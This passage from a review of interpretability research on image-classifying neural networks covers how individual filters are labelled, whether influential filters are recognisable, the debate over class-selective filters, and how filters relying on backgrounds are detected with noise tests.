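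Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what the extremes of a function can reveal. Suppose a filter's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and one knows which image gives 0 and which gives 10. For any other image, a guess of 5 is never wrong by more than 5. Without knowing more about the network, no method can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same extremes but give quite different activations for other images. Real filters may be more predictable than this worst case, and the human tests show that extreme images do carry some information. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using synthesised images together with real ones, and only for exploring a network, not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

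### Network Dissection

Network Dissection replaces a person's impression with a measurement. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to VGG-16, a CNN trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. For each filter, the procedure is as follows:

1. Enlarge the filter's feature maps to the size of the images, and keep the positions with the top 1% of activations across the whole collection.
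2. Use a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which concept, to outline 1,825 concepts in the same images. They include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
3. For each concept, calculate the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the filter's region and the concept share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.
4. Label the filter with the concept that has the highest IoU.

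If the filter's region has 100 pixels, the concept has 300 and they share 40, together they cover 100 + 300 − 40 = 360 pixels, so the IoU is 40/360, or about 11%. Bau and colleagues add up the shared and combined areas over all images before dividing, so every image in which the concept appears but the filter does not respond also lowers the score.

The researchers left out filters with an IoU below 4% when they listed the concepts matched in the last convolutional layer. The remaining filters matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One of them, unit 150, matched aeroplanes with an IoU of only 9.0%, yet its peak activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on aeroplanes and on everything else, so guessing would give 50%.

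An IoU of 9% is far above chance. If the filter's region and the concept each covered 1% of all pixels and overlapped only by chance, the expected IoU would be about 0.5%. Most concepts also cannot get a perfect score, because the filter's region always covers 1% of the total area. If a concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 20% even when every strong activation falls on the concept. A filter will also score low if it responds only to part of an object, such as an aeroplane's tail, or if its coarse feature map blurs the outline.

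For the same reason, two filters with the same IoU can differ greatly in how selective they are, that is, in how much of their region lies on the concept. With an IoU of 9%, about a sixth of unit 150's region lies on aeroplanes if aeroplanes cover 1% of all pixels, and about half does if they cover 5%.

The accuracy of 85.6% is also easy to misinterpret. ImageNet's validation set has 100 pictures in the two aeroplane classes and 49,900 in the others. If the filter's errors were spread evenly, about 86 aeroplane pictures and 7,200 other pictures would pass the threshold. An activation above this threshold is therefore poor evidence of an aeroplane, even though aeroplanes activate unit 150 more than most things do. The test also uses whole pictures, so a filter that responded partly to open sky could do well on it. The IoU is a better check on where the filter responds, although it is weaker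 than the classification test as evidence that the association holds for new images.

The choice of concepts also limits what the method can find, because it always returns the best match on its list, however poor. La Rosa and colleagues found that Network Dissection's labels for the last layer of a ResNet-18 had an average IoU of just 5%. Labels that combine up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", raised the average to 8%, but longer labels tend to increase the IoU whether or not they describe the filter better. When the researchers applied their own method for combining concepts to untrained networks, it still produced labels, mostly mixtures of colours and very common concepts. A label is therefore meaningful only if it fits better than the labels produced for a network with random weights.

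### Automatic labelling

Outlining concepts pixel by pixel takes a great deal of annotation. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids this by using a vision-language model, trained on captioned images to score how well a text fits an image. The model scores every word on a long list against every image in a collection, and the filter is labelled with the word whose scores best match its activations on those images. The list can include anything that has a name, and changing it requires no new annotation.

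A simpler approach uses the labels that a dataset already has. Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, tagged each filter of a VGG16 with the classes that activated it most on average. One filter's tags were "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", so they inferred that it detects a black and yellow pattern. The method averages over whole classes, so it takes moderate activations into account as well as extreme ones. But it can only output class names, so a person still has to guess what the classes have in common.

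More recent systems produce more detailed descriptions. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) score each filter for every concept on a fixed list, such as 49 attributes and names of animals, and trace how the concepts in one layer relate to those in the next. They tested it on small CNNs of three and five layers. The scores for an image region always add up to 1, so a filter that detects something missing from the list will still appear to detect something on it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which studies a model that processes both images and text, has an AI model write a free-form description from up to five top-activating samples. The AI model then tries to use this description to tell new activating samples from random ones. Adding heat maps to the samples typically improved the result by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

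Such checks matter because a fluent description is easy to believe, but they can also be faulty. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports shortcuts in the data used to score explanations of language models' features, which could inflate the scores. Human judgement is still the reference point. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) develops ways for crowd workers to evaluate automatic explanations, and Dreyer and colleagues ran user studies to check their automated measures of how clear a component's concept is.

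Another check is to generate images from the description and measure the response to them. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, did this for nerve cells in the visual cortex of monkeys, using computer models of the cells. For 96.1% of the cells in area V4, images generated from the description produced a response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random images did so for about 10%. The same test would work for filters. It can show that the described feature is enough to activate a filter strongly, but not that nothing else activates it.

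### Top activations and typical ones

A filter contributes to the output whenever it is active, not only when it is at its strongest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a filter's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set the filters in a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how wrong its probabilities are) on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They then added up the sizes of these changes, counting both helpful and harmful effects.

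| Images with the highest activations | Share of a filter's effect, all layers | Share in the last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| top 15 images (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| top 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| top 2% | 10% | 14% |
| top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| top 50% | 77% | 85% |

Each of the top 100 images matters more than seven times as much as an average image, but together they account for very little of the total because there are so few. MILAN, a well-known labelling method, uses only the top 15 images, and *CLIP-Dissect* in its usual setting relies on the top 100. Network Dissection has a similar limitation because it discards all but the strongest activations.

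Looking only at the images that activate a filter most strongly can mislead, because moderate activations don't always have the same cause as strong ones. One filter that Oikarinen and Weng examined responded to birds throughout, though to different kinds at different strengths. But another, number 136, responded to snow and skiing when it was most active and to dogs and similar animals at lower activations, so someone who looked only at its top images would have missed the dogs.

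La Rosa and colleagues looked for such changes by dividing each filter's activations into five ranges and labelling each range separately. In their ResNet-18, one filter's labels went from streets in general to streets in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Another filter's labels were a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. They judged that about 85% of 128 filters responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study that considered only the highest activations had found 31%. La Rosa and colleagues stress that their judgements are subjective.

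Some weak activations have no meaning to discover. In the lowest of the five ranges, 93% of the labels were of the kind that the method also gave to untrained networks. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) blocked one range of activations at a time and found that the network's predictions depended on more than the highest range, though the lowest, unspecialised activations mattered least. The middle of the range therefore deserves the most additional attention. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found that images with mid-range activations of a network's output units could expose spurious patterns that the top images did not show.

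Some of the apparent change in meaning occurs because a dataset may contain few images of a given concept. *CLIP-Dissect* reports that its labels fit the top 0.1% of images quite well, but that the top 1% and 5% often show concepts only slightly related to the label. Each class makes up just 0.1% of ImageNet's validation set, so even for a perfect goldfinch filter, most of the top 1% would be other images that barely activate it. One therefore has to check the strength of the activations as well as their percentiles. In *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery*, Guo and Farrell (2025) plotted images from each filter's whole range in order of activation, and found that images with stronger activations were more likely to contain the filter's pattern.

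Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a filter as a weighted sum of concepts that covers its whole range. For number 136, the description begins

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

A description of a filter can be tested by using it to predict the filter's activations on new images. A vision-language model estimates the probability that each concept in the description is present in an image, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the predicted activation, which is compared with the real one. A different model must write the description, because a single model could attach the same wrong meaning to a word in both steps, and the description would still score well. Unlike a comparison with only the images that activate the filter most strongly, this test also covers weak and moderate activations.

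The gap matters less when a filter responds mainly to one class. Its top 100 images may then include nearly all of that class's 50 validation images, in which case they show its role in that class fairly well. Top images are most likely to mislead when a filter serves several classes. Suppose that filter 136 were among the top contributors to the class "beagle". Someone who judged it by its top images would see snow and conclude that the network relied on a background, although the filter might be responding to the dog. To judge a filter's role in one class, it is safer to look at images of that class, including those that activate the filter only moderately.

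## In photograph classifiers, are the most influential filters recognisable?

The most direct evidence comes from an old network, AlexNet. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) asked people what each of the 256 filters in its fifth and last convolutional layer responded to, and measured how much each filter affected the network's scores. The network had first been trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained further to detect twenty kinds of object, such as cars, cats and bottles. The study used 16 of those twenty kinds.

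### Labelling the filters of an AlexNet

For each pair of a filter and a class, an annotator saw the ten pictures of that class in which the filter responded most strongly, darkened except where the filter was active. The annotator decided whether the bright areas covered the same concept in at least seven of the pictures. If they did, the annotator named the concept and marked it as a part of the object, as background or as something else. Otherwise, the annotator could answer "no" or "not sure".

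With 256 filters and 16 classes, this made 4,096 questions, which two expert annotators divided between them by class. To check their agreement, each also labelled one of the other's classes, and they gave the same answer 79% of the time. Because most of the answers were "no", two people answering at random with the same overall frequencies would agree about 62% of the time. The broad pattern in the results is therefore more trustworthy than any single label.

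Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured a filter's influence on a class by setting the filter's feature map to zero and recording how far the class score fell, averaged over the pictures of that class. They counted a filter as influential if this drop was more than twice the standard deviation of the drops for all 256 filters. On average, only about nine filters per class were influential.

| The filter responds to | All 256 filters | The nine or so influential ones |
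|---|---|---|
| a part of the object | 7% | 40% |
| background | 3% | 4% |
| something else | 10% | 30% |
| nothing consistent | 78% | 18% |

(The columns fall short of 100%, presumably because of the "not sure" answers.)

Recognisable filters were much more likely to be influential here. For a typical class, about 18 filters responded to a part of the object, and roughly one in five of them was influential. Of the 200 or so filters that responded to nothing consistent, fewer than one in a hundred was influential.

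Even so, most of the influential filters were not part detectors. Many of those labelled "something else" responded to a piece of a part, such as the bottom of a bicycle wheel, or to several parts at once, such as a bird's wing and tail. People can describe such patterns, and if these count, about three quarters of the influential filters were recognisable. But people would not normally divide a bicycle or a bird into these units. Nearly a fifth of the influential filters had no description.

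The influential filters also mattered as a group. The average class score was 69.2 with the network intact. Removing the nine or so influential filters lowered it by 48.6, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by only 28.8. The two drops add up to more than the original score, so they are not shares of it. Still, a few filters can account for much of what drives a class score, though the others also have a substantial effect.

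Some of the link between influence and recognisability may come from the way the study counted. The annotators judged each filter separately for each class, so a filter that reliably detects wheels could count as responding to "nothing consistent" in its ten strongest responses to pictures of bottles. The same filter would also have little effect on the bottle score. A filter that barely responds to a class will therefore tend to look both meaningless and unimportant for that class. Because filters were judged class by class, the 78% does not mean that 78% of them were meaningless for every class. A better test would compare influential filters with uninfluential ones that respond just as strongly to the same class.

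A filter's label could also change from one class to the next. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may detect a more general pattern that people are not aware of. All three parts touch the ground, which may be a clue, but the experiment does not show whether the filter detects one feature or three.

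### Cropped pictures and a lenient test

The figure of 4% for background is weak evidence about ordinary photograph classifiers. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues gave the network only the box around each object, with a thin margin, so the images contained little road or grass for a filter to detect. The network was also trained on such boxes, which made it less likely to learn to rely on surroundings. Singla and Feizi, who used whole ImageNet photographs, did find influential filters that respond to backgrounds.

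The labelling test was also lenient, because it used only ten pictures per class and ignored everything else that activated the filter. By this test, the layer had filters for 59 of the 105 object parts outlined by hand in the picture collection. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compared this with a much stricter test, in which filters had to detect a part wherever it appeared, place a box around it with reasonable accuracy, and not respond elsewhere. Only 34 of the 105 parts had filters that passed.

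The researchers found this even after making two adjustments to help the filters match the parts. A filter's response covers a large square region of the picture, so they trained a small add-on to shrink and shift that region to fit each part. They also searched for the best combination of filters for each part, in case several filters detected it together. With these adjustments, the layer detected horses' torsos well but people's feet hardly at all.

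False alarms caused most of the failures. For 71 of the 105 parts, some combination of filters found more than half of the examples, but many of these combinations also responded to other things. So if a filter's ten strongest responses to cars all fall on wheels, that shows that wheels activate it strongly, but not that only wheels do. This matters for judging influence, because false alarms also contribute to the score.

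### Which parts the network uses

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out one part of the object at a time and recorded how much the class score fell. The parts that lowered the score most tended to be the ones that the filters detected best, with a correlation of 0.65. Size must explain some of this, because large parts scored higher on both measures, and blacking out a horse's torso removes much of the horse. But some fairly small, distinctive parts, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, were also easy to detect.

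The network did not always rely on the parts a person would choose. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, but windows mattered most for buses, probably because bus wheels are often blocked from view in this collection. The head mattered for cats and the torso for horses, and many of the cat pictures were close-ups. These are all core features, but which ones the network relied on depended partly on how people take photographs.

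The task also mattered. The filters of an AlexNet trained to recognise places detected object parts less well than those of an AlexNet trained to recognise objects, with average detection scores of 18.1 and 24.2 out of 100. Parts such as a cat's ear are less useful for recognising places, so judging whether that network's influential filters are recognisable also means looking for whole objects, materials and surroundings.

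### Snow, mountains, houses and trees

Bau and colleagues tested this on the VGG-16 whose filters they had labelled by Network Dissection. They removed the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and measured how well the network could still distinguish each of its 365 kinds of place from all the others. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

The four filters that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them together lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%, little better than guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. (This second figure is for choosing the right class out of 365, so guessing would give 0.3%.)

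They then did the reverse, keeping the top twenty filters and removing the other 492. Accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, although the network was almost useless for classification in general. They ranked the filters on training images and measured accuracy on new ones, so the result does not come merely from picking filters that happened to matter for the test pictures.

The pattern held across the other classes. Removing the twenty most important filters for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the 492 least important reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the AlexNet study provides that each class depends on a small number of filters, because it covers many more classes and tests the network both without the top filters and with only those filters.

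The four filters are easy to name, but they only partly match what an expert would use to recognise a ski resort. A person describing a ski resort would mention snow and mountains, and in a picture of a place these are part of the scene, not a background to it. But none of the four features is specific to ski resorts. An alpine village in January has all of them, and a skier would probably look for lifts and pistes. These filters are also only one example, and the network's accuracy stayed well above chance without them, so the other important filters must have supplied much of the evidence.

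Bau and colleagues called a filter important to a class if it was among the top four for that class, then counted how many classes each filter was important to. Filters important to many classes matched their concepts better, as measured by IoU, than filters important to only one class or none. A filter for trees is useful for recognising forests, parks and ski resorts, so it makes sense that widely used filters would correspond to common, nameable things.

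The measure may explain part of this pattern, however. A concept that occurs in only one kind of place covers so little of the total image area that even a filter that detects it perfectly will have a low IoU. The concept may also be missing from the list of concepts. A filter that matters to only one class could therefore respond to something recognisable, such as a chairlift, and still get a low score.

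### The dispute over class-selective filters

A second line of research reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. It asked whether the filters that respond mainly to one class are the important ones. Morcos and colleagues measured this class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the filter's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all the other classes. A filter that responds equally to every class gets 0, and one that responds to a single class gets 1. If the two means are 3 and 1, the selectivity is 2/4 = 0.5.

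Morcos and colleagues then removed filters one at a time and recorded the effect on the network's loss over all test images. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the more selective filters tended to be less important, with a rank correlation of −0.43. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. Similarly, removing highly selective filters from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did no more harm than removing unselective ones. They concluded that trying to understand networks by studying highly selective filters, or by synthesising images for them, "may be misleading".

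The result for early layers is not very surprising, since every class depends on unselective filters such as those for edges. The result matters more in later layers because researchers usually look there for filters with a clear meaning.

Zhou and colleagues replied that a filter's importance should be measured by its effect on individual classes rather than on overall accuracy. One of their examples was the bed filter described earlier. Another filter responded to waterfalls, and removing it lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 percentage points. In the last convolutional layer of the same place-recognising AlexNet, more than half of the filters each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, although none changed overall accuracy by as much as one point.

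Zhou and colleagues tested whether such losses were due to chance by replacing the layer's filters with random mixtures of them that carried the same information, then removing one mixture at a time. Removing a mixture reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing an actual filter did, so individual filters specialise in particular classes.

Zhou and colleagues agreed with Morcos and colleagues that selective filters matter less to overall accuracy. But the more selective a filter was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the class that depended on it most. Filters that closely matched a nameable concept also tended to produce larger losses for single classes when removed, though this link was weaker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it was weaker because such filters spread their contributions over many classes, which fits the later finding by Bau and colleagues.

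A filter's match with concepts could also help predict which class would suffer most if the filter were removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on filters from three networks, using each filter's match with a long list of concepts as input. For filters in two other networks, it correctly picked the worst-hit of 365 classes 39% of the time. Knowing that a filter responds to beds, for example, therefore gives some information about which classes depend on it.

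The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The damage to a class, such as bedrooms, is the relevant measure of whether a network relies on recognisable filters to identify it.

### Later work on selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective filters at all. Removing filters from a trained network cannot answer this, so they added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. This let them raise or lower selectivity throughout a network with a single setting.

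Lowering selectivity did surprisingly little harm. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing it by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. In a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by more than two percentage points. Raising it made every network perform worse. A further check showed that most of the selectivity had gone, rather than moved into combinations of filters.

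This is good evidence that a CNN can classify photographs without class-selective filters. It is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' findings, since a normally trained network can depend on filters that a differently trained network would not need. It does not show that a network can do without recognisable filters, because penalising filters for preferring one class discourages a filter for beagles' faces but not one for fur, which many classes share.

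Leavitt and Morcos also point to redundancy as a reason for the conflicting results. They cite 2018 work by Amjad and colleagues, who found selective filters unimportant when they removed them one at a time but useful when they removed many together.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed growing numbers of filters from ResNet-50s at different stages of training on ImageNet, either starting with the most selective filters or in random order. In the early and middle layers, random removal always did more damage, as Morcos and colleagues would have predicted. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective filters first did more damage throughout training.

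So even by overall accuracy, selective filters are important in the part of the network that feeds the class scores, which is also where Singla and Feizi's top filters came from. The earlier ResNet-50 result may differ because of redundancy, since Ranadive and colleagues removed many filters together.

They also offer an explanation for why early and middle layers have selective filters. Selectivity in those layers rose sharply in the first few passes through the training data, then mostly faded. Preventing the rise made the networks learn worse, while suppressing selectivity from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Many of the selective filters that remain in those layers may therefore be left over from early in training, when they were useful.

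In the most recent test of this kind, *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues trained a very small CNN, with 224 filters, on CIFAR-10. They labelled each filter with the class it favoured most, and for each class switched off eight filters with that label. They tested only images that the network had originally classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Switching off the labelled filters lowered accuracy to 61.7%, whereas switching off eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

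The effect grew with the number of filters removed. Removing three selected filters did 11.2 points more damage than removing three random ones, and removing eight did 34.7 points more. No single filter was decisive, which again suggests that the evidence for a class is spread across several filters. The method worked for nine of the ten classes. The exception was deer, where the difference was only 4.7 points. Chouman and colleagues note that the network had fewer filters selective for deer than for any other class.

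They also tried the opposite, multiplying the activations of eight selected filters by 30, 50 or 70. This changed the network's answer to the class the filters were labelled with in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. Multiplying an activation by 50 produces values that the later layers have probably never received, so this test is weaker evidence than the removal test of how the network normally works.

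The drop to 61.7% supports Zhou and colleagues' position, because it measures the damage to the class that the filters favour. It doesn't conflict with the finding of Morcos and colleagues, who measured the damage to all classes together. The test used only images that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy could only fall, and the drop looks larger than it would on ordinary test images. The comparison with random filters is still fair in this respect.

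### Is class selectivity the same as meaning?

None of this work on selectivity asked people what the filters responded to. In the CIFAR-10 study, software labelled each filter with the name of a class. One first-layer filter responded most to automobiles, with a mean activation of 0.154, but its mean for frogs was 0.142, which is too close for the filter to be called an automobile detector. Chouman and colleagues describe it as a general-purpose detector of simple features.

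Selectivity does not measure whether a filter is recognisable. Suppose some fine texture, which nobody can describe, occurs only in pictures of frogs. A filter for that texture would have a selectivity close to 1 and might be very influential, but it would have no meaning in the sense used here. The vertical-edge filter in the first section is easy to describe, but it would have a selectivity close to 0 because pictures of every class contain vertical edges.

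Selectivity also doesn't show whether a filter encodes a core feature or a spurious one. If most boats in the training pictures are on water and few other things are, a filter for water will be selective for boats. Removing it will lower accuracy on boats, just as removing a hull filter will. Both filters will therefore pass a test that selects filters by class and removes them.

The formula can also be misleading because it uses averages. Suppose a filter has an activation of 10 for one in ten pictures of lamps and one in a hundred pictures of everything else, and 0 for the rest. Its mean activation is 1 for lamps and 0.1 for everything else, so its selectivity is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, which looks high. But the filter misses nine in ten pictures of lamps, and in ImageNet's validation set it would respond to about 5 pictures of lamps and 500 of other things.

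Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on thousands of units in an AlexNet. They concluded that the formula used by Morcos and colleagues gave misleadingly high values, as did another popular measure, the share of a filter's 60 most activating images that belong to the same class. The most selective units missed many pictures of their class, responded to many pictures of other classes, or did both. The same was true of filters in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier researchers had described as object detectors.

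Gale and colleagues conclude that CNNs do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion about what the filters mean, because they scored the units against whole classes. A filter that responds perfectly to wheels would fail as a detector of sports cars, because it would also respond to lorries and would miss sports cars photographed from above. Their results do show that a selective filter is not a reliable sign that the class it responds to most is present. The strict test by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, which looked for parts instead of whole objects, had a similar result for most parts and is better evidence of whether filters have a recognisable meaning.

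Class selectivity is therefore at best a rough guide to what a filter encodes. It shows which class activates the filter most strongly, but people still have to look at the pictures to find out why.

### Influential features in newer networks

For newer networks, researchers seldom label the influential components separately from the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, randomly chose the 767 units in their study of nine networks, so their results describe typical units rather than those that most influence a prediction.

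Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, selected features by influence, but in six vision transformers rather than CNNs. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used these features instead of the networks' own units, many of which respond to several unrelated things. For each of 559 images, they took the three features that contributed most to the prediction, measured by activation times gradient.

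People saw a synthesised image of each feature and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heat maps. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a click on the strongest point, median scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the six networks. In a separate task, people described the features in their own words, and a vision-language model scored how well each description fitted the feature's images. The descriptions also scored above chance for every network.

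The most influential features in these transformers were recognisable to a fair degree. This test is in one way more demanding than the choice between two photographs used in earlier studies, because people click on a single new image and have no wrong answer to rule out. When Colin and colleagues repeated the older test with reference images that carried almost no information about the unit, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for a ResNet-50, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer.

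However, the study has no comparison group of uninfluential features, so it cannot show whether more influential features are also more recognisable, as they were in the AlexNet. It also excluded features that were active in more than a tenth of all image patches, which may have removed some broad textures and backgrounds. Finally, a person can point to a feature without knowing whether it belongs to the object.

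The best scores came from a transformer trained on labelled images in the traditional way. The four newer general-purpose models of similar size, including CLIP and two versions of DINO, all scored lower. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, even though it scored lowest for locating features and second-lowest for how well the descriptions fitted.

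## When do high-contribution filters respond to the background or to artefacts?

Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet dataset records which of a CNN's top contributors respond to the object and which to something else. It uses whole photographs, whereas the AlexNet study used cropped ones.

### Salient ImageNet

For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi took the five filters in the last layer of a ResNet-50 that contributed most, on average, to the class score. They showed five crowd workers the five images that activated each filter most, out of those the network assigned to the class. Each image came with a heat map of where the filter was active and a copy altered to activate it even more. The workers also saw the class's name, its definition and three example photographs. They chose whether the highlighted pattern was on the main object, on a separate object or in the background. A filter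 counted as spurious for the class if most of the workers chose a separate object or the background.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs of a class and a filter (14%) to be spurious. At least one filter was spurious in 93 of the classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five filters were spurious, perhaps because photographs seldom show these things without a keyboard, a wearer or a car seat. Filters ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so a longer list might well have contained a larger share of spurious filters.

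Singla and Feizi then checked whether labels based on five images held for more. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and for each spurious filter they took the 65 that activated it most. Workers compared the heat maps for the top five of these images with those for the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 filters (95%), most workers said that both sets highlighted the same thing, so these labels apply beyond the original five images. But the check covered only the top 5% of each class's images. Weaker activations may have a different cause, as they did in the filter that responded to snow when most active and to dogs at lower activations.

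*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. Of the 5,000 class-filter pairs, 630 (12.6%) were spurious. These occurred in 357 classes, and in 15 of them all five filters were spurious. This time the study checked the labels on the top 260 images per filter. The highlighted pattern stayed the same for 96% of core filters but only 87% of spurious ones.

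### What the labels can support

Singla and Feizi took their filters from an unusual network, one trained adversarially. In adversarial training, a program slightly alters each training image in whatever way most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered images. Filters trained this way tend to respond to patterns that people can see, which makes them easier to label, but the network is less accurate. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) puts its accuracy on ImageNet at 57.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training may also increase the use of backgrounds, since Singla and colleagues found that it made ResNets more sensitive to regions outside the object. An ordinary CNN could therefore have a lower share of spurious filters and a higher share of unrecognisable ones.

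The choice of classes made only a small difference. Singla and Feizi picked their first 232 classes because networks did extremely well or extremely badly on them. In the other 768, about 12% of the pairs were spurious, compared with 14% in the first 232, and 34% of the classes had at least one spurious filter, compared with 40%.

A more serious limitation is that workers could not answer "nothing recognisable". A filter that responded to some nameless texture on a dog's coat counted as core because the heat map fell on the dog. In the AlexNet study, where annotators had that option, nearly a fifth of the influential filters had no consistent concept. The 87% of filters judged to be core therefore respond somewhere on the object, but people may not recognise what they encode. The workers' written reasons also suggest that they relied mainly on location. They mentioned the highlighted regions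 more than 1,200 times but the altered images, which might have revealed what the pattern was, only 29 times.

Szandała and Maciejewski (2021) point out in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus* that a network that recognises cabs by the colour yellow would also pass a test of location.

The workers' lack of expertise matters less for the question they answered, because a non-expert can see that a heat map covers a branch and not the bird. But the workers could not say whether the part of the bird it covered was one an ornithologist would use. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label, and workers called a dog's limbs spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable.

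### Adding noise to the object or its surroundings

Singla and Feizi also tested whether a network needs the pattern that a filter responds to, by making that pattern harder to detect. They enlarged the filter's feature map to the size of the image, scaled it to run from 0 to 1, and used it as a mask for random noise:

noisy image = image + σ × (noise × mask)

People can still easily recognise a picture after noise with σ = 0.25 is added. Singla and Feizi preferred noise to black patches because a network is not trained on pictures with holes in them. They ran the test on an ordinary ResNet-50, using the 65 images for each filter.

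The most striking case was the class "drake" (a male duck), which the network classified with 95.4% accuracy without noise. Noise over the regions of the two spurious filters, which included water, lowered accuracy by 42 and 46 percentage points. Noise over the regions of the three core filters, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 5 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious filter, noise over some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise over some core region. This criterion is generous because a class can meet it with just one core feature that the network doesn't need.

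Singla and Feizi examined another flaw in the comparison. Water fills more of a picture than a duck's head does, so the same σ adds more total noise to the water. They repeated the test with stronger noise in the core regions to equalise the totals. The result held for "drake", where noise in the core regions now caused a drop of at most 17 points, still far below 42, but it did not hold for some other classes.

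| Class | Loss from core region, same σ | Loss from core region, similar total noise | Loss from spurious region |
|---|---|---|---|
| lycaenid (a butterfly) | 3 | 17 | 43 |
| ostrich | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| bulbul | 5 | 29 | 28 |
| jacamar | 0 | 38 | 22 |
| coucal | 0 | 42 | 28 |
| house finch | 3 | 60 | 25 |

(Losses are in percentage points. One image out of 65 is worth 1.5 points.)

For the last three birds, the order reversed, so the first version of the test had exaggerated the network's reliance on their surroundings.

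The same results show that a filter's rank is a poor guide to whether the network needs it. Filter 925, which appears to detect water, was the top contributor for both the red-breasted merganser, another duck, and the hippopotamus. Noise over its region caused a drop of 3 points on mergansers and 28 on hippopotamuses. For "bullet train", the top contributor was also spurious, and noise over its region changed the answer for only one image in 65.

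Averaged over all the classes, four ordinary CNNs lost about as much accuracy from noise over spurious regions as from noise over core ones. Singla and Feizi concluded that such networks do not distinguish between the two. Singla and colleagues later found faults in this comparison. The two averages came from different sets of images, and the masks for spurious regions often covered part of the object. In their revised test, they used the same images for both, widened the core mask to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside it as spurious. They summarised the result as

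relative core sensitivity = (A_core − A_spurious) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a))

Here A_core is the accuracy with noise everywhere except the core region, A_spurious is the accuracy with noise on the core region, and a is the average of the two. The divisor is the largest gap between the two accuracies possible for that average, which allows comparison between networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. A value of 0 means both regions matter equally, and 1 means the gap is as large as it could be.

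A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way had an accuracy of 74% without noise, 52% with noise on the background and 12% with noise on the object, which gives a value of about 0.62. Background noise reduced accuracy substantially, but object noise reduced it nearly three times as much. Across 42 existing models, the value averaged 0.41 for CNNs and 0.23 for transformers. The revised test is better, and its results contradict the claim that networks treat objects and backgrounds alike.

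### Photographs without the usual background

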